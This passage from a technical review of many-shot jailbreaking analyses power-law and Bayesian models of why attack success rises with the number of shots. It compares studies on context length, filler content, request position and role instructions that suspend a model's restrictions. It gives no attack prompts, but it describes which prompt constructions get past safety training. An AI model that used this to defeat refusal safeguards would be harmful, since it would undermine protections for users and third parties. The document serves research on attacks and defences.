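Anil and colleagues omit the factor of one half, which changes the size of the gap but not the exponent. Doubling the number of shots halves the distance to the limit. If the attack is 8 percentage points short of its limiting success rate at 32 shots, it should be 4 points short at 64 and 2 points short at 128. As long as the limiting probability is above zero, the negative log-likelihood also follows the power law, with $\alpha = 1$ and a floor of $K = -\log f(x+v)$.

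In this derivation, more shots help the attacker only if $\operatorname{tr}(HV)$ is negative, which roughly means that $f$ flattens out as it approaches its limit. That is plausible when the attack is close to its ceiling. The expansion is also of little use for the first few shots, where $h_n$ can be far from $v$.

### The same curve from dilution

The toy model has a second source of a power law. Every prompt opens with a special start-of-sequence token, and a real attention head will give it some weight. A head's weights are proportional to the exponentials of its raw scores. Suppose the start token's score is lower than each shot's by $\delta$. Its share of the attention is then

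$$s_n = \frac{e^{-\delta}}{n + e^{-\delta}}$$

and the head writes a mixture of what it reads from the start token and what it reads from the shots:

$$h_n = s_n\, v_{\text{start}} + (1 - s_n)\, v$$

This version leaves out the random variation between shots. If the start token scores higher than the shots, $\delta$ is negative. With $\delta = -3$, $e^{-\delta}$ is about 20, so the start token gets 80% of the attention at 5 shots, 50% at 20 and 7% at 256. The linear term of the expansion is no longer zero, and the distance to the limit is proportional to $s_n$. Once $n$ is well above 20, $s_n$ is close to $20/n$, so the exponent is again 1.

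Arora and colleagues argue that the toy model cannot be the real mechanism. In their view it predicts a curve that levels off only at high shot counts, whereas the formulas that fit real models best level off at both ends. This is a fair criticism of the averaging term, although the expansion behind it was never meant for small $n$. It does not work against the start-token term, because dividing through by $e^{-\delta}$ gives

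$$s_n = \left(1 + \frac{n}{e^{-\delta}}\right)^{-1}$$

This is a bounded power law with $n_c = e^{-\delta}$ and an exponent of 1, and it is finite at zero shots.

The start-token term is also a form of attention dilution, since a fixed piece of text loses its share of attention as other text arrives. The start token carries no safety information in the toy model, but the algebra would be the same for a system instruction that supports refusal. The change could then be described as the examples gaining influence ($1 - s_n$ rises), in line with the learning explanation, or as the instruction losing it ($s_n$ falls), in line with the weak-signal explanation. Both descriptions give the same curve because the two shares sum to one. They would predict different results only in the filler test, where ordinary text replaces the examples.

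Both terms predict an exponent of 1 for every task and model size, but fitted slopes do not match this. Anil and colleagues found steeper slopes for larger models, and Ackerman and Panickssery measured a slope of only 0.013 for insults.

Very shallow slopes are weaker evidence against the toy model than they seem, because most of the negative log-likelihood of a long answer reflects its exact wording and hardly changes. If the total after $n$ shots were $380 + 20/n$, the part that changes would have an exponent of 1. The total would fall from 400 at 1 shot to about 380.4 at 48, and a straight line through those two points on a log-log plot would have a slope of only 0.013. The actual curve would bend visibly, however, with half of its total fall between the first and second shots. The variation with model size is harder to explain, since differences in the constant term do not account for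 all of it. Anil and colleagues left testing the toy model to future work, so it shows only that a transformer could produce a power law in this way.

### Examples as evidence about the assistant

In the Bayesian account, a model learns during pretraining to infer what kind of writer produced a text, because the training data comes from many kinds and the inference helps it predict the next word. In a many-shot jailbreak, the model infers whether the assistant in the conversation is an ordinary one that refuses harmful requests or one that complies. Each shot is evidence that the assistant complies.

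Let $\rho$ be the probability the model gives to a complying assistant before it has seen any examples. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{complying} \mid n)}{P(\text{ordinary} \mid n)} = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} + n g$$

where $g$ is the evidence in each shot, the logarithm of how much likelier the shot is from a complying assistant than from an ordinary one. On this view, safety training makes $\rho$ small but leaves intact what the model knows about how a complying assistant would answer.

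Arora and colleagues turn this into a formula for the probability of the next demonstrated answer. With $P_+$ and $P_-$ for the probabilities of that answer under the demonstrated behaviour and under the alternative, and $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ for the two priors, it is

$$P(\text{next answer} \mid n) = \frac{P_+^{\kappa n+1}\rho_+ + P_-^{\kappa n+1}\rho_-}{P_+^{\kappa n}\rho_+ + P_-^{\kappa n}\rho_-}$$

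The derivation treats all examples as identical. The efficiency $\kappa$ allows a real example to count for more or less than one full update, so the evidence per shot is $g = \kappa \log(P_+/P_-)$.

For example, with $P_+ = 0.9$, $P_- = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.05$, each shot adds about 0.11 to the log-odds. This $\kappa$ is within the range that Arora and colleagues fitted for Llama-3.1-8B on jailbreaks and undesirable personality traits (0.026 to 0.067). The table shows the probability of a complying assistant for two priors.

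| Shots | Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 | Prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 32 | 3% | 0.003% |
| 64 | 53% | 0.1% |
| 96 | 97% | 4% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 56% |

The odds become even at 63 shots in the first column and at 126 in the second, so making the complying assistant a thousand times less likely only doubles the number of shots an attacker needs. This broadly matches the finding that ordinary safety training changes the intercept of the power law much more than the slope.

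Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a general version of this result before the first studies of many-shot jailbreaking. They treat a model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with weight $\rho$, and a well-behaved one. They assume that each sentence written by the bad component adds, on average, at least $\beta$ to the log-likelihood ratio in its favour. There is then a prompt of

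$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\rho} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as the bad component, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed difference on a behaviour scale from −1 to 1. Such a prompt exists however small $\rho$ is, provided it is not zero.

The theorem holds only if a model is such a mixture. Wolf and colleagues could not extract a bad component from Llama 2 13B, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and prompted the original chat model with text sampled from that copy. They estimated that $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{\rho}$ was about 3, and the chat model's behaviour changed after roughly three sentences. Claude 2.0 needed dozens of examples before it answered many harmful requests, so each example apparently carried much less evidence. This may be partly because text from a fine-tuned copy of the same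 model is close to ideal evidence, whereas an attacker's examples usually come from elsewhere.

### How well the Bayesian formula fits jailbreaks

Arora and colleagues built a many-shot jailbreaking dataset from HarmBench requests. An uncensored model wrote the answers, all of which began with the same compliant phrase, and the researchers measured the probability of that phrase. Measuring only the phrase avoids most of the problem with long answers. But a phrase that appears in every shot is also easy to copy, so a higher probability does not necessarily mean the model would comply with the request.

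All the formulas fitted the jailbreak data much worse than the averages across tasks suggest. On personality questions, by contrast, the error was at most 11% of the mean probability for every model and formula. The table shows the errors on the jailbreak data for four of the seven models.

| Model | Bayesian | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 35% | 35% |
| Gemma 7B | 42% | 63% |
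| Gemma 2B | 121% | 123% |

Dividing by the mean inflates the error when an attack rarely works, which may explain some of the worst figures. Even so, the good overall fits come mainly from tasks where the model has nothing to refuse.

Arora and colleagues also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the instruction-tuned version. Tuning lowered the prior for unsafe behaviour, but with enough shots the posterior still approached certainty. They conclude that instruction tuning changes only the prior and not the model's knowledge of each behaviour, but their fitted parameters do not show that only the prior changed. The efficiency $\kappa$ fell by more than half on all three personality traits and more than doubled on the jailbreak data, from 0.015 to 0.035. The fitted $P_+$ for the compliant phrase, which is the ceiling of the curve, dropped from 0.85 to 0.39. No single value is very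 reliable, because these parameters can partly compensate for one another in a fit.

Arora and colleagues' experiments with small models trained on artificial text are a cleaner test because the true prior is known. The text came from five sources in equal proportions, and the fitted priors were roughly equal. When they fine-tuned the models on one source to suppress the others, a small amount of training changed the priors a lot but changed the models' knowledge of each source much less. Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, disturbed that knowledge more and made all the formulas fit worse. This matters because developers use some form of preference training on most chat models.

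Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\beta$ was about five times as large for the chat model as for its pretrained version. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but, as a side effect, easier to recognise from examples, which would raise both $\log(1/\rho)$ and the evidence per shot.

Given only the first 5% of each curve from the artificial-text models, the Bayesian formula predicted the rest with an error of 4.9%, against 6.2% for the power law and 11.4% for the bounded version. Given the first 10%, the plain power law was more accurate than the Bayesian formula for the three largest models. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian, because formulas with no Bayesian basis fit about as well.

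### Why the evidence would accumulate slowly

Once a simple Bayesian learner assigns a probability close to 1 to a complying assistant, the remaining probability shrinks exponentially, as $e^{-gn}$, rather than as a power law. In the worked example with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, going from 64 to 128 shots cuts the odds against a complying assistant from about 0.9 to 0.0008. Over the same range, a power law with $\alpha = 0.5$ and no floor would divide the negative log-likelihood by only 1.4.

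Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, handle this by letting each new example count for less than the one before:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{complying} \mid n)}{P(\text{ordinary} \mid n)} = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} + \gamma\, n^{1-\alpha}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence. Lowering the prior then buys more protection. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.87$, prior odds of 1 to 1,000 again become even at 63 shots, but odds of 1 to 1,000,000 now take about 252 shots instead of 126.

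This formula fit well in tests by Bigelow and colleagues. It reproduced the S-shaped curves for personality questions on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 shots, and its predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. Results for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B were similar. But the held-out data came from different strengths of activation steering (adding a direction to the residual stream), so the test did not require predicting longer prompts from shorter ones. The formula also fit a harmless task in which the examples swap the meanings of sentiment labels, with a correlation of 0.96.

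The account is circular as an explanation of the power law. Bigelow and colleagues derive $n^{1-\alpha}$ by assuming that the loss on the $n$-th example falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. They take the method from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which makes the same kind of assumption about loss during training. Wolf and colleagues note that their theorem still holds if the evidence per sentence declines as a power law, but this is also an assumption.

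Averaging could explain the power law without circular reasoning. If each question has its own value of $g$, the doubt about each one could shrink exponentially while the average over questions follows a power law. Bigelow and colleagues report that their model describes averages better than raw data, which is consistent with this idea but far from proving it. A more direct test would be to plot the curve for each question separately, over many random choices of examples. If the individual curves were exponential, averaging would be enough to explain the power law, but a power law on every question would need another cause.

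Even a perfect fit would not show that the evidence in the examples moves the log-odds, $C - R$. The Bayesian account holds $R$ fixed as the prior and lets $C$ grow, but a long context that reduced $R$ by $\gamma\, n^{1-\alpha}$ would produce exactly the same curve. To distinguish the two explanations, an experiment has to change what the examples demonstrate while keeping the prompt length the same.

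## Length of the context versus content of the examples

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, by Kim and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to vary a prompt's length and content separately. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with eight kinds of material, from harmful exchanges to placeholder Latin, and concluded that length is the primary factor in the attack's success. Their tables support a weaker claim. Some models do fail abruptly near the limit of their context window, but even there the success rate against one model ranged from 15% to 95% depending on the material.

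### Rise, fall and rebound

Kim and colleagues tested open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They discarded every request that Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 or GPT-4o would answer without an attack, leaving 50 requests. Each prompt contained an instruction, then the filler, then one of these requests. They ran each experiment five times with the examples in different orders. GPT-4o judged the answers, mainly by whether the tested model had agreed or refused.

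The experiment used three opening instructions: a plain one that asks for a helpful assistant, a role instruction that tells the model its usual restrictions are suspended, and a well-known explicit jailbreak. The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-70B answered as the number of harmful examples, each about 250 tokens long, increased.

| Shots | Approximate tokens | Plain instruction | Role instruction | Explicit jailbreak |
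|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 87 |
| 2 | 500 | 0 | 49 | 91 |
| 8 | 2,000 | 0 | 4 | 21 |
| 32 | 8,000 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 128 | 32,000 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 256 | 64,000 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 512 | 128,000 | 78 | 88 | 78 |

Success rises early, falls, and rebounds at the end. The early rise depends on the instruction, since it is missing from the plain column. The explicit jailbreak works 87% of the time with no examples, but adding 32 examples of harmful compliance nearly stops it from working. Neither explanation of many-shot jailbreaking predicts that more examples would make a model safer.

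Success plausibly falls because the added text dilutes the instruction, just as it would dilute a safety instruction. Success also falls when the filler is a collection of essays, from 91% at 8,000 tokens to 17% at 64,000 with the role instruction. This fits dilution better than the possibility that Llama 3.1 recognises a run of harmful examples as an attack because Meta trained it against long-context attacks.

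The rebound is about the same size under all three instructions, so the instructions don't cause it. It is also very sharp. If every request behaved alike, a power law with a slope of 0.5 would have raised success from 4% to only about 10% over the last doubling. A Bayesian learner could produce the jump more easily, since its log-odds would need to rise by about 5 over the last 256 examples, after a similar rise over the first 256.

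The best evidence for length comes from varying the number of examples in a context of fixed length. Kim and colleagues filled 128,000 tokens with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. With the role instruction, the attacks succeeded 88%, 85% and 80% of the time against Llama-3.1-70B, and 92%, 87% and 64% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B. Using sixteen times as many examples therefore did not raise the success rate. However, the total amount of harmful text was the same in each case, and a model may well learn more from an answer of 1,000 tokens than from one of 60.

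In-context learning of harmful compliance also can't explain the results with meaningless text, which doesn't demonstrate compliance with a harmful request. When Kim and colleagues replaced the examples with questions and answers in placeholder Latin, attacks on Llama-3.1-70B succeeded 0% of the time with 256 examples and 76% of the time with 512.

The rebound might, however, reflect how close the prompt is to the model's limit, where safety training may have covered few positions, rather than the number of tokens. The Llama and Qwen models support at most about 128,000 tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro has a much longer window, and it showed no rebound with repeated text. As the number of copies grew to 512, attack success fell from 14% to 1% with a harmful exchange and from 13% to 3% with a harmless one. The rebound was also far from universal among the models at their limit. With harmful examples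 and the role instruction, success at 128,000 tokens was 14% for Qwen2.5-14B, 4% for Qwen2.5-72B and 0% for both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B.

### The same length with different content

If length were the main factor, different fillers of the same length should have similar effects. The next table gives success rates at about 128,000 tokens, all with the role instruction, for the two models with the clearest rebound.

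| Filler | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 85 | 87 |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 68 | 50 |
| Harmless exchanges | 33 | 71 |
| One harmful exchange, repeated | 79 | 4 |
| One harmless exchange, repeated | 85 | 8 |
| Essays | 15 | 68 |
| Meaningless exchanges | 76 | 10 |
| Meaningless prose | 95 | 18 |

Results vary enormously within each column, and the fillers that work differ between the two columns. Qwen2.5-7B failed when the context contained varied, meaningful text, whether or not that text was harmful, but repeated or meaningless text barely affected it. Llama-3.1-70B showed the opposite pattern on several rows and was safest with essays. What happens near the limit therefore depends on length, content and model together.

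Content matters just as much in very short prompts. With the role instruction and no examples, Llama-3.1-70B answered 3% of the requests. Adding one meaningless exchange of about 245 tokens raised this only to 4.5%. A harmful exchange of the same length raised it to 47%, and a harmless one to 83%. A single exchange is not a long context, so this early vulnerability has little to do with length.

These figures are rough. With only 50 requests, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The error bars in the original probably also leave out variation from the choice of examples. In the main experiments, the standard deviation over the five runs was about 3 points after one harmful exchange. In the repetition experiments, which seem to have used a different exchange in each run, it was 31 points. A different first example could have considerably changed the comparison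 between harmful and harmless exchanges.

### What the role instruction hides

Kim and colleagues used the role instruction in all their experiments with harmless, repeated and meaningless filler. They used the plain instruction only with harmful examples. So they showed that harmless text can make an existing jailbreak work better, but not that harmless text alone makes a model answer harmful requests.

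In-context learning still does not easily explain why meaningless prose raised the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 2% to 42% at about 16,000 tokens. The rate then fell to 5% at full length. The model may recognise the role instruction as an attack when the harmful request follows immediately, but fail to connect the two when thousands of tokens separate them. A safety signal would then weaken with length, but that signal would concern the combination of instruction and request, and an ordinary many-shot jailbreak has no such instruction.

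The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave more harmful answers as the number of harmful examples grew, but it resisted harmful requests after harmless examples. The instruction-tuned version was more resistant than the base version after harmful examples and less resistant after harmless ones. Kim and colleagues call this an inverse relationship that needs further study. Harmful examples presumably work on a base model only as demonstrations. The tuned model may be more vulnerable after harmless examples partly because it is more likely to follow the role instruction, which a base model hasn't been trained to follow.

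Another reason to doubt the comparison between harmful and harmless examples is that the harmful ones were unusually ineffective on Llama-3.1-8B. With the role instruction, success was 0% at every length from 4 shots up. On the same model, Ma and colleagues reached 45% with 64 shots, and Shah and colleagues also reached 45% with the many-shot baseline in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*. Part of the difference must come from the filtering of requests, since Kim and colleagues kept only those that models reliably refused. Their plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels may also have contributed, since Ackerman and Panickssery found that replacing this model's standard role labels almost stopped the attack on harmful requests. If the harmful examples hardly worked because of their format, their failure to beat harmless ones is weak evidence about the effect of content in general.

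The examples did have some influence. As in Ackerman and Panickssery's test with made-up labels, the reference harmful answers became steadily more likely on Llama-3.1-8B, even while attack success stayed near zero. Kim and colleagues took this as a reason to measure success instead of likelihood.

### Narrow and diverse examples

Anil and colleagues tested the effect of content more directly by giving Claude 2.0 examples from different categories than the final requests, which all came from their deception category. The attack failed when every example came from the discrimination category, but when the examples came from all the categories except deception, it worked about as well as with deception examples.

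Length does not easily explain this. Both kinds of prompt contained the same number of harmful exchanges, so they should have diluted the model's safety signals to a similar degree. The exchanges may have differed somewhat in length between categories, but nothing suggests the difference was large enough to turn success into failure.

Topic made some difference even when the examples were diverse. Across the four categories of harmful request, leaving the target category out of the examples reduced success in most cases, although success continued to rise with more shots. In a separate HarmBench experiment, choosing examples from the same category as the final request helped, mainly at low shot counts. HarmBench had too few requests per category to fill the longer prompts, so those prompts repeated some examples. It seems that relevant examples work best and that an attacker without them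 needs varied ones.

The Bayesian account explains the result if it includes a third kind of assistant. Suppose the model considers an ordinary assistant, one that complies with every harmful request, and one that complies only with requests for discriminatory content. Call the prior probabilities of the last two $\rho_{\text{all}}$ and $\rho_{\text{narrow}}$. Discriminatory examples are about equally likely from either, so they leave the ratio between the two unchanged. After many such examples, the ordinary assistant is ruled out, and

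$$P(\text{complies with a deceptive request}) \approx \frac{\rho_{\text{all}}}{\rho_{\text{all}} + \rho_{\text{narrow}}}$$

Adding more examples on the same topic will not raise this. Training text presumably contains many bigoted writers who give no advice on fraud, so $\rho_{\text{narrow}}$ could be by far the larger of the two. Diverse examples rule out the narrow assistant too, so compliance spreads to topics that none of the examples covered.

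*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), a theoretical study of attacks that combine text with other inputs such as images, gives a slightly different reason why diverse examples work better. It considers only two kinds of behaviour, safe and harmful. Examples from the same semantic category partly repeat each other, so a diverse set supplies more independent evidence. Narrow examples are therefore weaker, but enough of them would eventually succeed. If the theory also included a third kind of assistant, their success rate would level off at a low value. Anil and colleagues observed only that the narrow attack failed at the lengths they tried, which is consistent with both predictions.

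Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for diverse examples when they compared a mixed set with six single-topic sets, including crime, privacy and cybersecurity. At full length, the single-topic sets succeeded against Llama-3.1-70B between 43% and 100% of the time, and the mixed set 85% of the time. Against Qwen2.5-14B, all six single-topic sets beat the mixed one, succeeding 32–72% of the time compared with 14%. They suggest this may be because their examples came from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write new ones. Models may have learned to resist harmful material they had already seen, in which case only novel examples would teach them anything.

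That explanation is incomplete because the sets differed in more than diversity. The single-topic sets drew on answers from an uncensored model, while the mixed set drew on existing question-and-answer collections. This could have given the single-topic sets an advantage unrelated to their narrowness. They also contained about twice as many examples, each about half as long.

The two studies also tested different things. Anil and colleagues used examples on different topics from the final request. Kim and colleagues used the same 50 requests with every set of examples, so some requests probably matched the examples' topics. All their prompts also included the role instruction, which tells the model to comply with everything. In the three-assistant account, this instruction raises $\rho_{\text{all}}$ directly, so diverse examples can raise it less. Their failure to find a benefit from diversity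 is therefore weak evidence against the topic-mismatch result.

### Harmless prose and the place of the request

Shah and colleagues removed the examples. They followed each of 80 harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless educational prose on a related theme, without any role instruction. As they lengthened the prose, success against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.7% to 58.8%, and against Qwen2.5-7B from 23.7% to 42.5%. Success against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 23% to 29%, a difference of about five requests. Success against Mistral-7B fell from 58% to 54.5% even though the model refused less often, so the longer context seems to have made it worse at producing a harmful answer.

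No example in these prompts demonstrates harmful compliance, so learning from examples cannot explain the increase for Llama and Qwen. Length alone cannot explain it either, because the effect was much smaller when Shah and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B unrelated text of the same length. They suggest that the model largely ignores unrelated text but attends to related text, which leaves less attention for the harmful request.

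The related prose could also work by making the request resemble a study exercise, since the harmful question is attached to a long educational text and the prompts told the model to base its answer on that text. The prose may also have helped the model write an answer detailed enough to count as harmful, although Shah and colleagues designed it not to contain the answer. Their control can't settle whether either explanation is right because the unrelated text was HTML, which differed from the educational prose in genre as well as topic. Educational prose on an unrelated subject would have been a better comparison.

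They then moved the request within a context of 20,000 tokens. As the request moved from the beginning to the end, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B steadily succeeded less often and the model refused more often. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded most often with the request at the beginning and least often with it in the middle, where the model refused least but apparently lost track of the request. A web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o was also less safe when the harmful goal came first.

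In a many-shot jailbreak, the request always comes last, which is where Shah and colleagues found models to be safest. The main increases they report come from prompts with the request at the beginning, so they probably overstate how much length contributes to many-shot attacks. The position result also counts against the simple explanation that refusal fails because a request arrives at an unfamiliar position, too far into the context. If that were the cause, requests at the end should have been the most dangerous.

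Context length has no consistent effect on refusal in more recent models. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful tasks to carry out with simulated tools and padded the context to up to 200,000 tokens. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew. By 200,000 tokens, its rate was about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but half the original rate according to its results section. GPT-5 refused nearly everything at every length.

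Grok 4 Fast refused less often but did not become more dangerous, because it could no longer use the tools reliably. At 200,000 tokens, it scored zero even on harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of its additional refusals. Padding generally hurt performance less when it came before the task than when it came after.

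GPT-4.1-nano's score on the harmful tasks also depended on the type of padding. It was highest with unrelated fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens and finally a list of other tasks. In the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, related text was the most effective padding. But GPT-4.1-nano's scores are for completing tasks with tools, so they partly measure how much each type of padding confuses the model.

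The collapse in ability may also explain part of the rebound at 128,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues did not report how well their models answered harmless questions at that length. Their judge mainly checked whether the model had agreed or refused, so some of the successes may be confused answers that contain no refusal.

### Why harmless exchanges are not neutral filler

Harmless questions and answers lengthen the context, but they also give the model examples of answering. Kim and colleagues infer from the success of harmless examples that models develop a general tendency to respond. If they are right, that tendency is a form of in-context learning, and the result supports the learning explanation as much as the length explanation.

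Harmless exchanges could equally make a model refuse more. In the two-assistant version of the Bayesian account, both the ordinary assistant and the complying one answer harmless questions, so the answers don't help distinguish them. But the questions provide some evidence for the ordinary assistant, which refuses harmful requests, because a conversation full of ordinary questions is more typical of it than of an assistant that people come to for harmful advice. The posterior-reweighting study likewise treats harmless examples as counter-evidence.

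In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested these possibilities on four models by varying the numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges independently. They used 1,404 harmful requests, each with two random sets of examples, and presented the examples as earlier turns of the conversation. Their prompts contained 4 to 128 exchanges.

They first asked whether only the total number of exchanges matters. Compliance generally rose as harmful exchanges replaced harmless ones in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B. It should not have changed if the models had learned a general rule of answering. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, rarely complied whatever the mixture, but the mixture still made a statistically significant difference in the longer prompts.

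They then fixed the number of harmful exchanges at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. To measure the effect, they fitted the probability of compliance $P$ with

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log(N_h+1) + \beta_2\log(N_b+1)$$

where $N_h$ is the number of harmful exchanges and $N_b$ the number of harmless ones. A positive $\beta_2$ means that harmless exchanges increase compliance with harmful requests. The last column below converts each estimate into the effect of adding 31 harmless exchanges, assuming natural logarithms.

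| Model | $\beta_2$ | Change in the odds of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | −50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | −46% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | −4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | +12% |

This experiment also tests length, because each added exchange makes the prompt longer. Compliance fell substantially in two of the four models and rose only slightly in one, whereas it should have risen in all four if longer prompts generally weakened refusal. Dai and Patel put the harmless exchanges first by default, so the harmful ones stayed next to the final request, and they found that later examples have much more influence than earlier ones. The drop therefore can't have happened because the harmful examples were too far from the request to have much influence.

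Length may still have an effect in these results, but one that the content of harmless exchanges outweighs. The prompts were also moderately long at most. Dai and Patel cut each exchange to 2,000 characters, so 128 exchanges come to roughly 64,000 tokens, and the large rebound in Llama-3.1-70B happened only in longer prompts.

Harmless exchanges made Llama-3.1-8B answer more harmful requests in the experiments by Kim and colleagues but fewer in those by Dai and Patel. The most likely reason for the difference is the role instruction. When the model has been told to comply with everything, harmless answers show the assistant accepting that role. Without that instruction, they show an ordinary helpful assistant, which also refuses harmful requests. The studies differ in other ways too, such as whether the harmless exchanges replaced the harmful ones or were added to them, so this explanation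 needs a direct test.

What a model learns from harmless exchanges in its context appears to depend on its training. Dai and Patel compared versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from different training stages. After supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, harmless exchanges increased the model's compliance with harmful requests. After direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, they no longer did. So the model did treat answering as a general habit early in post-training, and preference training separated ordinary helpfulness from harmful compliance.

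Dai and Patel also opened every demonstrated answer with a fixed string to see whether models would copy it. Some models dropped the string whenever they refused a request, but others included it even in their refusals. A model can therefore learn from the examples and still refuse, so a low success rate does not mean the examples had no effect.

### A design that would separate the factors

No published experiment independently varies length, content and the position of the request. Hadeliya and colleagues came closest, but they ran only some of the combinations, and none of their fillers contained examples of harmful compliance. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) varies length more cleanly, testing the same 100 harmful goals with 0, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens of added text. But it splits each goal into fragments scattered through the text, so a longer context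 also makes the goal harder to piece together.

A fully crossed design would test every combination of context length, filler type and request position (before or after the filler), using a plain instruction throughout. Each comparison below changes one factor.

| Comparison | Factor isolated |
|---|---|
| 2,000 or 100,000 tokens of unrelated prose | Length |
| 100,000 tokens of prose, with or without 16 harmful exchanges replacing some of it | Demonstrations of harmful compliance |
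| The same harmful requests, answered or refused in the examples | Compliance, as opposed to harmful subject matter |
| Harmless exchanges, or prose of equal length on the same subjects | Demonstrations of answering |
| Related or unrelated prose in the same style | Relevance to the request |
| The request before or after the filler | Position |

The second comparison separates the number of shots from the length of the prompt, which usually increase together. The third is perhaps the most informative. Examples in which the assistant refuses contain the same harmful requests as examples in which it complies, and can be just as long, so they should dilute a safety signal about as much. But if the jailbreak works through in-context learning, examples of refusal should make the model more likely to refuse.

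The results could go into an extended version of the formula that Dai and Patel used. With $L$ for the length of the context in thousands of tokens and $D$ for the distance from the request to the answer, it becomes

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_H\log(N_h+1) + \beta_B\log(N_b+1) + \beta_L\log(L+1) + \beta_D\log(D+1) + \beta_{HL}\log(N_h+1)\log(L+1)$$

A pure learning explanation predicts a positive $\beta_H$, with $\beta_L$ and $\beta_D$ near zero. If length weakens refusal regardless of content, $\beta_L$ or $\beta_D$ should be positive. A positive $\beta_{HL}$ would mean that each example has a larger effect in a long prompt, as expected if a weakened refusal signal made learned behaviour more likely to override refusal. A smooth formula would miss a sudden failure at the end of the window, so the experiment should include models with different context limits and compare them both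 at equal lengths and at equal fractions of their windows.

Researchers would need to record refusals and harmful answers separately, and to put harmless questions in the same places to check that the model still works. They would also need more than 50 requests. Detecting a difference between 45% and 55% with the conventional 80% chance of success takes about 390 requests per condition if each condition uses separate requests. With 50, the smallest difference they could detect as reliably is about 28 percentage points. Using the same requests in every condition lowers these numbers. Dai and Patel ran 2,808 evaluations per condition, but only at lengths where the rebound had not yet appeared.

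## How attention spreads thin over a long context

The simplest way length alone could weaken refusal is through attention. Each attention head divides a fixed total of attention across the text, so adding text leaves less for the harmful request. The size of this drop depends on how high the head scores the request relative to the rest of the text.

### The share a passage keeps

To set its weights at position $i$, a head first computes a raw score $s_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to and including $i$. The score is higher the better the content at $j$ matches what the head is looking for. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

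$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Suppose a request has $m$ tokens, the rest of the prompt is $N$ tokens of filler, and each request token scores $\Delta$ higher than each filler token. The request's share of the attention is then

$$A = \frac{m\,e^{\Delta}}{m\,e^{\Delta} + N}$$

The start-token term in the toy model of the power law is the case $m = 1$. For a 30-token request with an advantage of $\Delta = 4$, $m\,e^{\Delta}$ is about 1,640. The request gets most of the attention until the context contains about that many filler tokens. Well beyond that point, its share is almost inversely proportional to the context's length.

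| Filler tokens | Share with an advantage of 4 | Advantage needed to keep 62% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62% | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 14% | 6.3 |
| 100,000 | 1.6% | 8.6 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for $\Delta$:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{N}{m} + \log\frac{A}{1-A}$$

The request's share of attention stays constant only if its advantage grows as the logarithm of the length, by 2.3 for every tenfold increase. A head that starts with a large enough advantage loses little. With $\Delta = 10$, the request would still get 87% of the attention among 100,000 filler tokens.

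A smaller share affects refusal only through what the head writes into the residual stream. Let $u_{\text{req}}$ be the amount the head would add to the refusal component if it attended only to the request, and $u_{\text{rest}}$ the amount if it attended only to everything else. It actually adds

$$A\,u_{\text{req}} + (1 - A)\,u_{\text{rest}}$$

For neutral filler, $u_{\text{rest}}$ is presumably close to zero, so the head's contribution shrinks along with $A$. Other text could make $u_{\text{rest}}$ positive, which would support refusal, or negative, which would work against it.

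### What the theory proves

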